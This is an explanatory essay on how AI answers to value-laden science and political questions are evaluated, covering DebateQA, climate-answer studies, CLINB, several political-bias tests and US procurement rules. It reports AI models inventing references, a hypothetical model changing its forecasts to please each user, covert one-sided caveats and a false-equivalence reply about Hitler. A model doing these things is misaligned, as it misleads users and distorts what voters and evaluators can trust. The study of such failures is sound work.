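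An analysis with a low m-value may still be correct, because most analysts may share a mistake that it avoids. But the analyst should explain the unusual choice and not present the result as if the data clearly established it. An evaluator could therefore give a low mark to an AI system that reports "immigration reduces support for social policies" based on one significant estimate, and a higher mark to one that reports how the answer changes with the measure and the comparison, even though nobody knows the true effect. The evaluator would still have to decide which analyses are defensible, and the reviewers' weak agreement suggests that experts would often disagree about this.

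## Questions that mix science with values

The teams in the immigration study disagreed about what their data showed. People can also agree on all the data and still disagree about what to do, as members of a city council may over fluoride. The National Center for Science Education's *Reasoning about Socioscientific Issues* classifies any question on a science topic that starts with "Should we" as a socio-scientific issue, because science alone can't answer it.

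Science teachers have used questions like these for decades. A teacher who gave marks for the "right" view on nuclear power would only be testing whether students agreed with them. Education researchers have therefore tried to mark the reasoning separately from the conclusion, and people who evaluate AI systems now face the same problem.

### How researchers mark students' reasoning

In *What Do Students Gain by Engaging in Socioscientific Inquiry?*, Sadler, Barab and Scott (2007) call this skill *socioscientific reasoning* and divide it into four practices. They interviewed 24 American sixth-graders who had just finished a ten-day unit on water pollution. Each student discussed two invented cases. In one, fish are disappearing from a bay, and wildlife managers and port authorities disagree about the cause. In the other, the government has fined a city for pollution from its coal plant. The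 mayor wants to build a nuclear plant and store the waste in caves under nearby mountains, but a citizens' group objects.

The interviewers asked whether the problem was difficult, why someone might disagree with the student's solution, and what else the student would like to know. The researchers then marked each practice from 1 to 4:

| Practice | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising complexity | Offers a very simple or illogical solution | Sees that people's interests conflict, and offers a tentative solution |
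| Taking several perspectives | Does not examine the issue carefully | Considers several perspectives without prompting |
| Seeing the need for inquiry | Thinks there is already enough information | Plans to collect both scientific and social data |
| Scepticism (Triveca) | Expects scientists hired by opposing sides to report the same things | Explains how conflicting interests could affect the reports |

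One student scored Level 1 for complexity by suggesting that Triveca use "that little sun thing that collects all of the sun stuff".

Two students could reach Level 4 on every practice and give the city opposite advice. Sadler and colleagues add that this doesn't make all perspectives equally defensible. But the rubric isn't completely neutral about conclusions, because its top level for complexity requires a tentative solution. A student who weighed everything carefully and then firmly backed the plant might lose marks. The rubric also gives no marks for scientific accuracy, although the researchers suggest that future versions might.

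Two researchers independently marked five of the interviews and agreed on more than 95% of the marks. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which matters most for perspectives, where over three quarters of the students were at Level 3.

Students' marks were less consistent across the two cases. The correlation was 0.76 for complexity and 0.73 for inquiry, but only 0.42 for perspectives and 0.37 for scepticism. The small spread of marks may explain the low figure for perspectives. Scepticism may depend on the topic, since it is easier to suspect bias in a dispute you know something about. The same could be true of a language model, so a good score on nuclear power is weak evidence of how well the model would handle vaccines.

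The choice of rubric can matter more than the topic. Minkley, Garrecht and Krell (2026), in *Assessing Socioscientific Argumentation*, collected 160 written answers to four medical dilemmas from 64 trainee biology teachers. They marked every answer with two similar schemes, both running from 0 to 4:

| Dilemma | Average mark, scheme 1 | Average mark, scheme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic modification of an embryo | 2.78 | 2.00 |
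| Abortion after a genetic diagnosis | 2.45 | 1.58 |
| Organ transplant without consent | 2.89 | 1.89 |
| Sale of embryos | 2.93 | 2.39 |

The main reason is probably that the schemes treat opposing views differently. Scheme 1 requires an opposing view only at Level 4, while scheme 2 requires reasons on both sides from Level 2 upwards. Someone who gave detailed reasons for only one side could reach Level 3 under the first scheme but only Level 1 under the second. Agreement between coders also varied widely, with Brennan–Prediger kappas from 0.46 to 0.95.

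A finished answer can also leave out how someone reached it. Ha, Park and Song (2022), in *Preservice Elementary Teachers’ Socioscientific Reasoning During a Decision‑Making Activity*, studied trainee teachers in South Korea who discussed when to reopen schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. Groups argued in the role of the education minister, a teacher or a parent. They tended to decide early and then pick evidence that supported the decision. The researchers saw this in records of the discussions, but a grader who saw only the completed worksheets, with a claim and its evidence, could easily have missed it.

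Current chatbots would probably reach the top level for perspectives, since they often list several sides of an issue without being asked. A rubric based on eleven-year-olds' answers is therefore unlikely to distinguish between good models, and tests of AI systems have used other measures.

### DebateQA: scoring an answer by the views it covers

*DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,941 questions it treats as debatable, such as "Does birth order influence personality traits?" Instead of a single reference answer, each question has several "partial answers", each of which states one viewpoint and explains it at length.

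The researchers took the questions from two existing datasets and the web. For each one, they retrieved three to five documents from domains they considered trustworthy, such as .edu and .gov. GPT-4 extracted the viewpoints and wrote an explanation of each. Three people checked whether the documents supported each partial answer and whether it addressed the question. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 on the first check and 0.60 on the second. The researchers removed 767 partial answers that at least two of the three had rejected.

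The first measure, *Perspective Diversity*, tests how much of the partial answers' content a model's answer contains. A small language model reads the answer with an instruction to restate it. A program then calculates how well the small model would predict the text of each partial answer, using a measure called perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(yᵢ))

N is the number of tokens in the partial answer, and P(yᵢ) is the probability the small model assigns to each one, given the answer and the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/3, the perplexity would be 3, and if every token had a probability of 1/6, it would be 6. A lower perplexity means the answer contains more of that viewpoint.

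The published formula sums the perplexities of all the partial answers to a question, but the reported scores are probably averages. Perplexity can't be less than 1, and there are nearly four partial answers per question, so a sum could hardly be as low as GPT-4o's score of 3.07.

The second measure, *Dispute Awareness*, is simpler. Another model reads the question and answer and returns 1 if the answer acknowledges a debate and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the share of answers that get a 1.

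Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Some of the results were:

| Model | Average length (tokens) | Perspective Diversity (lower is better) | Dispute Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 434 | 3.07 | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B | 432 | 3.09 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 395 | 3.12 | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 199 | 4.63 | 86% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 72 | 6.56 | 79% |

The 12 models rank almost the same on Perspective Diversity as they do on answer length, with no model's place differing by more than one. OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for length, but Xu and colleagues did not adjust theirs, so a short answer that covered the most important disagreement well would probably score badly.

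The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked for a detailed answer and said the question was debatable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Perspective Diversity score improved from 4.63 to 2.35, which is better than GPT-4o's score with the basic prompt. The original ranking is therefore better evidence of how much models write by default than of how many views they can present.

There is good evidence that the measure matches what people prefer. Three annotators ranked five models' answers to 100 of the questions, and the measure's ranking correlated with theirs at up to 0.825. The annotators' rankings correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.91, according to the first version of the paper, *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024). However, people can agree that an answer is comprehensive without noticing that one of its views is false.

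### What raters notice in climate answers

Tests of answers about climate change focus more on the science. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) used research on science communication to choose eight qualities of a good answer. Four concern presentation (style, clarity, correct language and tone) and four concern knowledge (accuracy, specificity, completeness and handling of uncertainty). Raters could also choose from 30 specific faults, such as "vague" or "biased".

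The 300 questions came equally from popular web searches, a list of common climate myths, and Wikipedia articles. Seven models answered each question in three or four sentences. Three people with a relevant education who had passed an admission test rated every answer. The raters also saw GPT-4's critiques, and any critique of an answer's content included passages quoted from Wikipedia.

The models wrote well but scored much lower on knowledge. The critiques had a large effect on the ratings, however. A separate group of raters, who had never seen such critiques, gave much higher marks to the same model, GPT-4:

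| Quality | With critiques | Without critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.35 | 4.45 |
| Tone | 3.26 | 4.35 |
| Accuracy | 3.67 | 4.49 |
| Completeness | 2.61 | 4.32 |
| Uncertainty | 2.21 | 3.38 |

The difference for completeness is 1.71 points. With critiques, the best and worst of the seven models differed by only 0.47 points on completeness, so the way the raters worked affected the scores much more than which model they were rating.

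To test whether the critiques helped raters find real faults, Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 examples that each contained a particular fault. A majority of the three raters found 77% of these faults with the critiques and 60% without them. This suggests the lower marks are at least partly deserved. But every example contained a fault, so the test couldn't show how often a critique persuades people to mark down a good answer. Raters did give higher marks when they found a critique unhelpful, which suggests they weren't just following it.

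Raters judging how an answer handled uncertainty could object that it failed to mention the uncertainty or that it failed to mention the scientific consensus. They made the first objection to GPT-4's answers about 77% of the time and the second about 10% of the time. Some of the objections about missing uncertainty may have been unfair, because a third of the questions came from a list of myths, many of which the evidence has clearly refuted. Asking for more uncertainty in answers about refuted myths could encourage false balance.

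These models are now old. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on questions that people had asked a climate chatbot. Climate scientists labelled each question as answerable from authoritative sources (36%), technically advanced (35%) or actively debated (29%). Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each question from people's comparisons of earlier answers, and the scientists edited it. The drafts impressed them, but some missed important details or sounded too confident, as the published literature tends to.

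Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged pairs of answers, and the researchers turned the results into ratings like Arena's. They also had two groups of people compare some of the answers. The "experts" were mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, while the "scientists" were six senior academics, five of whom had held leading roles in major climate reports. The ratings below are comparable only within a column:

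| Source of answer | Model judge | Experts | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| Expert or advocate helped by a weaker model | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

The model judge put GPT-5 first, the experts put it last of these five, and the scientists put it second. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the experts had got used to Gemini's style while helping to build the dataset. GPT-5's answers were terser, used more mathematical notation and had no images. The missing images mattered more to the experts than to the scientists. The scientists judged only 72 pairs, which the researchers had picked because the experts and the model judge disagreed on them. The resulting ratings have margins of error of more than 100 points either way.

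The groups therefore disagreed about how well an answer explained the science, even without having to decide what to do about climate change. Some of this disagreement is about what makes an explanation useful, so knowing more about the climate wouldn't resolve it.

The models ranked similarly on all three types of question. Huebscher and colleagues conclude that a question's difficulty has little effect on the quality of the answers, but the ratings can't show this because they only compare models with each other. All the models could have done worse on debated questions and still ranked the same.

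The models invented between 10% and 25% of their references, depending on the model. When the researchers stopped telling the judge which links were real, o3's rating rose from 1019 to 1321, even though about a quarter of its links were fake. Current models may invent fewer references, especially if they can search the web, which the tested models could not. But real references don't guarantee a good answer. Bulian and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between an answer's accuracy rating and whether Wikipedia supported its main points. That kind of check also can't detect important omissions, because it covers only what an answer includes.

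### Marking an answer about a nuclear plant

An evaluator can make these problems more manageable by sorting an answer's claims according to how someone could check them. Suppose a resident of Triveca asks, "Should this region build a nuclear plant?" An invented answer might contain these claims:

| Claim | Kind of claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The government has fined Triveca for air pollution | Settled fact | Check the official record |
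| The plant would leave no radioactive waste | Settled fact | Compare with a reference answer |
| The plant would open within ten years | Uncertain forecast | Ask for a probability and compare it with the record of similar plants |
| Cleaner air is worth the risk of an accident | Value trade-off | Check whether the answer presents this as a choice and describes the alternatives fairly |

The first claim is true and the second is false, because nuclear plants produce radioactive waste. A grader can mark both without an opinion about the plant. Researchers can also test models on many facts like these. *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compared models' answers about the usual climate at 15,395 places on land with historical climate data.

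The third claim is about the future, so the grader should ask how confident the model is. When the outcomes of many such forecasts are known, an evaluator can use the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the plant opened late, an 80% forecast that it would open on time would score 0.64, and a 30% forecast would score 0.09. A single result is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because an event with a probability of 80% should still fail to happen one time in five.

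If Triveca decides not to build, nobody will know whether the plant would have opened on time. The grader then has to rely on how long similar plants took to build, and experts may disagree about which plants are similar. A good answer would include a range, the basis for it, and what could make it wrong.

No record or later event can show whether cleaner air is worth the risk of an accident. The grader can still check whether the answer presents this as a judgement about priorities, explains who would benefit and who would bear the risk, and makes a recommendation that follows from its stated priorities. People who hold each view can say whether the answer describes it fairly.

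Another useful test is to change the user's priorities. One resident might care most about clean air, and another about leaving no waste to later generations. The model could reasonably give them different recommendations, but its facts and forecasts should stay the same. A model that gives the first resident a 70% chance of opening on time and the second a 30% chance is changing its forecast to suit the user.

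Some claims must be split into a factual part and a value judgement before anyone can test them. For example, "The plant would be safe" combines an estimate of the chance of an accident with a judgement that this chance is low enough. Two graders might also disagree about whether a claim is factual or a value judgement, so an evaluator should measure how often they agree on this before trusting their marks.

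The three kinds of claim should also have separate scores. If each factual claim in the table counted equally, the answer would get 50% for facts. Adding ten true but trivial facts about reactors would raise this to 92% (11 out of 12). In a combined score, those extra facts could hide a badly overconfident forecast or a value judgement presented as a fact.

### When covering more views rewards false balance

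The National Center for Science Education states that human activities are the main cause of global warming. Suppose a test like DebateQA nevertheless listed three viewpoints on the cause: greenhouse gases from human activities, natural cycles, and that nobody knows. Answer A explains the evidence for greenhouse gases and says nothing about the other two. Answer B says that scientists are divided and presents all three views as equally plausible. The perplexities might be:

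| Viewpoint | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 2 | 3 |
| Natural cycles | 6 | 3 |
| Nobody knows | 7 | 3 |
| Average (lower is better) | 5 | 3 |

Answer B misleads the reader, but it scores higher than answer A on Perspective Diversity and gets a 1 for Dispute Awareness, while answer A gets a 0.

Xu and colleagues warn that users might take a broad list of views on climate change as evidence that they are all equally valid, and that a model could raise its Dispute Awareness by treating settled facts as open. They intended the dataset for legitimate disagreements based on evidence, so they used only trusted domains. But this doesn't guarantee that every viewpoint is reasonable. Their own illustration of the method includes the view that crop circles are "signs left by extraterrestrial beings". A university web page can report a belief without endorsing it, and a program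 that collects viewpoints may not distinguish the two.

The best defence of the measure is that covering a view doesn't require endorsing it. Someone who has heard that natural cycles explain global warming may learn more from an answer that describes this idea and explains why the evidence contradicts it than from one that ignores it. Such an answer could score nearly as well as answer B. Perspective Diversity therefore doesn't require false balance, but it can't reliably distinguish a fair rebuttal from a false claim that the matter is open.

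Sorting the claims first would solve much of this problem. In the Triveca example, an evaluator could reward an answer for covering different views on how much risk is acceptable, but not for including the false claim that nuclear plants produce no waste. For forecasts, which fall in between, an answer should include the estimates that the evidence supports and give more weight to the better-supported ones.

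An evaluator can also err in the other direction by treating every unwelcome argument as false balance. The National Center for Science Education describes presenting "all sides of the issue" as a common form of resistance to climate science. Its examples include claims that cutting emissions would cripple the economy or that major policy changes aren't politically feasible. People may well use these claims as tactics, but they are also forecasts, and some versions could be true for some policies. A grader should test whether they are accurate, whatever the speaker's motives.

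### When a consensus hides a choice

Rewarding agreement with experts avoids answer B's mistake but can cause a different one. Suppose a rubric gives points to any answer that "states the scientific consensus", and a model tells the resident of Triveca that "scientists agree the city should build the plant". A judge that applied the criterion literally might give this answer full credit.

A survey could show whether most scientists favour the plant. Even if they do, their expertise covers matters such as the likely effects of radiation, but not how much risk the residents should accept in return for cleaner air. Like the argument that Cheney should fluoridate its water because fluoride reduces tooth decay, the answer presents a choice between priorities as a scientific finding.

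Bulian and colleagues noticed that models often appealed to "scientific consensus" in general terms where a human expert would cite specific evidence. They warn that readers may see such appeals as arguments from authority, and cite research suggesting that these can be surprisingly unpersuasive.

There is still a strong case for rewarding answers that include the expert consensus. Most people can't check climate models or reactor designs themselves, so the consensus may be the most useful information an answer can give them. Bulian and colleagues also cite evidence that learning about the consensus on climate change can lead people to support action. Leaving the consensus out to stay neutral could mislead readers as badly as false balance does.

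Experts can also agree on advice that depends on a goal. For example, engineers can test the claim "If Triveca wants to stop burning coal within 15 years and avoid power cuts, it will need another reliable source of electricity." Because the "if" clause states the goal, residents can see it and reject it.

Many goals are so widely shared that an answer needs to state them only when they conflict with other goals. Nobody in Triveca wants more air pollution, so defending clean air would be tedious unless it conflicted with another goal, such as cheap electricity or keeping waste out of the mountains. A grader could therefore give credit for an accurate report of what experts agree on, and deduct it if the answer turns that agreement into a recommendation without saying which goal it puts first.

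## Political slant: testing answers that have no agreed centre

After checking the facts in an answer about Triveca's nuclear plant, a grader still has to decide whether the answer treats both sides fairly. Tests of political slant try to measure this on issues that divide political parties. A model is slanted if its answers tend to favour one party or ideology, so an evaluator needs a neutral point to measure from, but Democrats and Republicans don't agree on where that point is. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which describes one such test, Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

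Each testing method therefore relies on its own definition of neutrality. A neutral model might be one that treats both sides equally, expresses no opinion, matches public opinion, or seems fair to people on both sides. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Questionnaires and forced choices

The simplest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of their answers places them on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

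*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of those studies had instructed the models to pick an option. Without that instruction, five of the ten models the paper tested gave at most one usable answer out of 62. Even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of the unusable replies, 63% set out arguments for both sides, which is reasonable but can't be scored by the test.

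The researchers then put more pressure on the models. In one prompt, they warned that if the model didn't choose, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two versions of GPT-4 still gave few or no usable answers, while the two versions of GPT-3.5 usually complied. An answer that a model gives only under this kind of pressure is weak evidence of what it would write for an ordinary user.

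Small changes in wording also shifted the results. Asking a version of GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved its result by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Both models in this experiment stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings, so the test gave a rough direction but not a precise position.

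Röttger and colleagues also had the same two models write freely, for example in a blog post, while still telling them to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral 7B, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed when writing freely. Neither model shifted from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. The multiple-choice format may have made the models more likely to agree with whatever they read. The researchers recommend limiting any claim about a model's politics to the kind of task the evaluator tested.

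These models are old, but newer ones also give lopsided answers when forced to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test run before the US midterm elections, in which Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI said the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

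A Princeton audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), supports OpenAI's point. In the last days before the vote, 160 people in five states asked their own ChatGPT accounts about the election. Two model judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Chatbots also mostly avoided recommending a party before Spain's general election, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). Convovo's test shows which way a model leans when a user insists on a name, but the Princeton audit is better evidence of what most voters see.

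It is also unclear what a neutral set of forced picks would look like. A model could split its picks evenly between the parties or pick whichever party most local voters support. Neither model did either. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

A Swedish study came closer to the kind of test that Röttger and colleagues recommend. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election. They classified just over 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, and compared them with the parties' positions. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The centre depends on which parties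 Sweden has, so the same texts might be well to one side of the centre in another country.

### The same request from opposing sides

Anthropic's test compares how a model treats requests from people who disagree. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks that range from persuasive essays to funny stories. One pair, for example, covers Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three criteria. Even-handedness means that both requests get similar depth, engagement and evidence, so a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. The other two criteria are whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refuses the request. Four of the six models scored as follows:

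| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. These scores aren't exactly comparable with those of the other models, because Anthropic ran both without the standing instructions, or system prompt, that it gave the others.

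The figures for opposing views are averages over both sides. A model could reach 46% by adding caveats to 46% of its answers for each side, or by adding them to 92% of its answers for one side and none for the other. An evaluator would have to report the two sides separately to show the difference.

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. It agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair of responses was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The six models tested scored about 90% on average. If every grader passed that share of the pairs, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.56 for the two model graders and only 0.17 for the human graders, though the humans may have passed a different share.

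The graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Graders therefore need a rule for bland answers, which can look fair while giving one side less help.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, introduces a stricter paired test. In it, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) pair subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They ask a model to argue for and against each one. A judge compares the wording of the two answers for signs of what they call covert bias, such as adding caveats for only one side, and this gives a score for Sentiment Consistency. A second score, Helpfulness Consistency,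 measures how helpful the answers are. They also ran Anthropic's test:

| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5 looks even-handed on one measure of equal treatment and much less so on another. In one example, it wrote a long list of criticisms of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead. A user who saw only one of these answers could not notice the difference.

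But the test works only if the paired subjects are alike. Obama and Reagan had different records, so an honest critic would say different things about them. A judge has to decide how much of the difference in wording comes from the subjects and how much from bias.

Helpfulness Consistency is the average of a judge's ratings of each answer as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, so it also doesn't measure consistency directly. If those ratings count as 0%, 50% and 100%, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as a model that partially helps both.

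### Loaded questions and expressed opinions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The liberal charged version refers to "racist border militarization", and the conservative charged version begins, "Our country is being invaded".

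GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores for less bias. It looks for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- amplifying the user's slant
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to answer without a good reason

This test comes closest to defining neutrality as expressing no opinion, although it also penalises one-sided coverage. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than those models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

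Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This could mean the models are easier to pull to the left, but the two sets may also differ in how provocative they are. An evaluator could test for that difference by first having people from both parties rate how provocative each question is.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

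### Asking voters which way an answer leans

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge the slant of AI models. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that across 180,126 evaluations, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. People saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Simply instructing models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

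In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run from late summer 2025. People rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, although its owner, Elon Musk, opposes what he calls "woke" AI. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they seemed unslanted.

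The people who use a model know better than its developer whether they feel fairly treated. Hall objects to companies using their own models to judge political bias, and the survey's results often differed from the models' grades. However, if half the raters thought an answer leaned left and the other half thought it leaned equally far right, its average rating would be neutral even though nobody had rated it neutral.

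The survey and Anthropic's test gave very different impressions of Grok in 2025. Something similar happened in 2026, when the *Washington Post* tested newer models on political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Yet the two models had almost the same even-handedness score in Phan and colleagues' comparison. A model can help both sides about equally when they ask for it and still lean one way when the question doesn't take a side.

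### One pair of prompts

An invented example shows how the four ideas of neutrality can conflict. Suppose Triveca is about to vote on its nuclear plant, and 70% of residents support it. A supporter asks two models for a leaflet saying the plant would give the city cleaner air. An opponent asks the same models for a leaflet saying the plant could have an accident. Model A writes two equally persuasive leaflets. Model B gives both people the same overview, with equal space for each side.

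| Idea of neutrality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Gives both sides the same help | Treats both sides alike but doesn't do either task |
| No expressed opinion | Passes if the grader treats the leaflets as the users' views | Passes |
| Matching public opinion | Gives a 30% minority half the space | Gives a 30% minority half the space |
| Seen as fair by both sides | Each leaflet looks slanted on its own | Probably passes |

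Model A is better for someone who wants campaign help, and model B for someone who hasn't decided how to vote.

Suppose the supporter also wants the leaflet to say that the plant would leave no radioactive waste, which is false. Model A writes the leaflet but corrects this claim. The opponent's leaflet has no errors to correct. A judge who looks only for symmetry could count this as adding a caveat for only one side. Some supporters might think the correction is slanted. If most residents believed the false claim, matching public opinion would mean repeating it. OpenAI's rubric handles this case better because it allows factual disagreement with the user.

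Removing the correction would mislead voters, and adding a needless caveat to the other leaflet would create false balance. A better test would give each side a false claim. The opponent's might be that the reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. An even-handed model should correct both claims equally firmly. A model that corrected only one would be biased, whichever side it favoured.

A fair test compares corrections of claims from each side that are equally false and equally important. The total number of corrections may still differ between sides, because one side may make more false claims on some topics.

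Hall gives an example of neutrality taken too far. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google quickly fixed the problem. A model can also be wrong in ways that favour neither side. In a Forum AI study, nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

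### Neutrality in government contracts

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the language models federal agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

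The order applies to slant in either direction, but the only example it names is one that conservatives usually criticise. A liberal might therefore doubt that officials would apply it evenly, while a supporter of the order could reply that it is reasonable for an order to name the problem that prompted it.

The order also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. None of the four methods measures intent, and a test of the model's answers would give the same results whether a slant was deliberate or accidental.

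In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires new contracts for language models to cover both principles and gives agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Sellers must at least provide a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. The memo doesn't set a passing score or choose between definitions of equal treatment. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

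The memo will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence*. By late 2026, agencies were putting the policy into contracts in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had proposed a clause with the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to the draft.

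The version that took effect on 19 October mostly dropped that phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias.

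The Pentagon kept closer to the original order. In a memo of 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them standard contract language that they can adapt to each purchase. A company that sells to both the Pentagon and the GSA may so face two descriptions of neutrality, and would still have to work out which test results satisfy them.

### Whether neutrality is possible

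Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model could be completely neutral. A moderate answer still takes a political position, and saying nothing can favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality gives priority to values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Neutrality is also technically difficult because models learn from human writing and ratings, and because a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer to a particular user.

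But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they describe eight ways for developers to approximate it, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer political questions is clear and treats everyone alike, but it withholds information that a voter may need. Presenting every reasonable view is more informative, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answer may become too long to be useful.

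Another approximation is to give the same answer whoever is asking. The Princeton audit measured how far ChatGPT departs from this by having participants ask their questions with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is small, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary, but it shows that an evaluator can measure one kind of neutrality by comparing ChatGPT's answers with each other, without finding the political centre.

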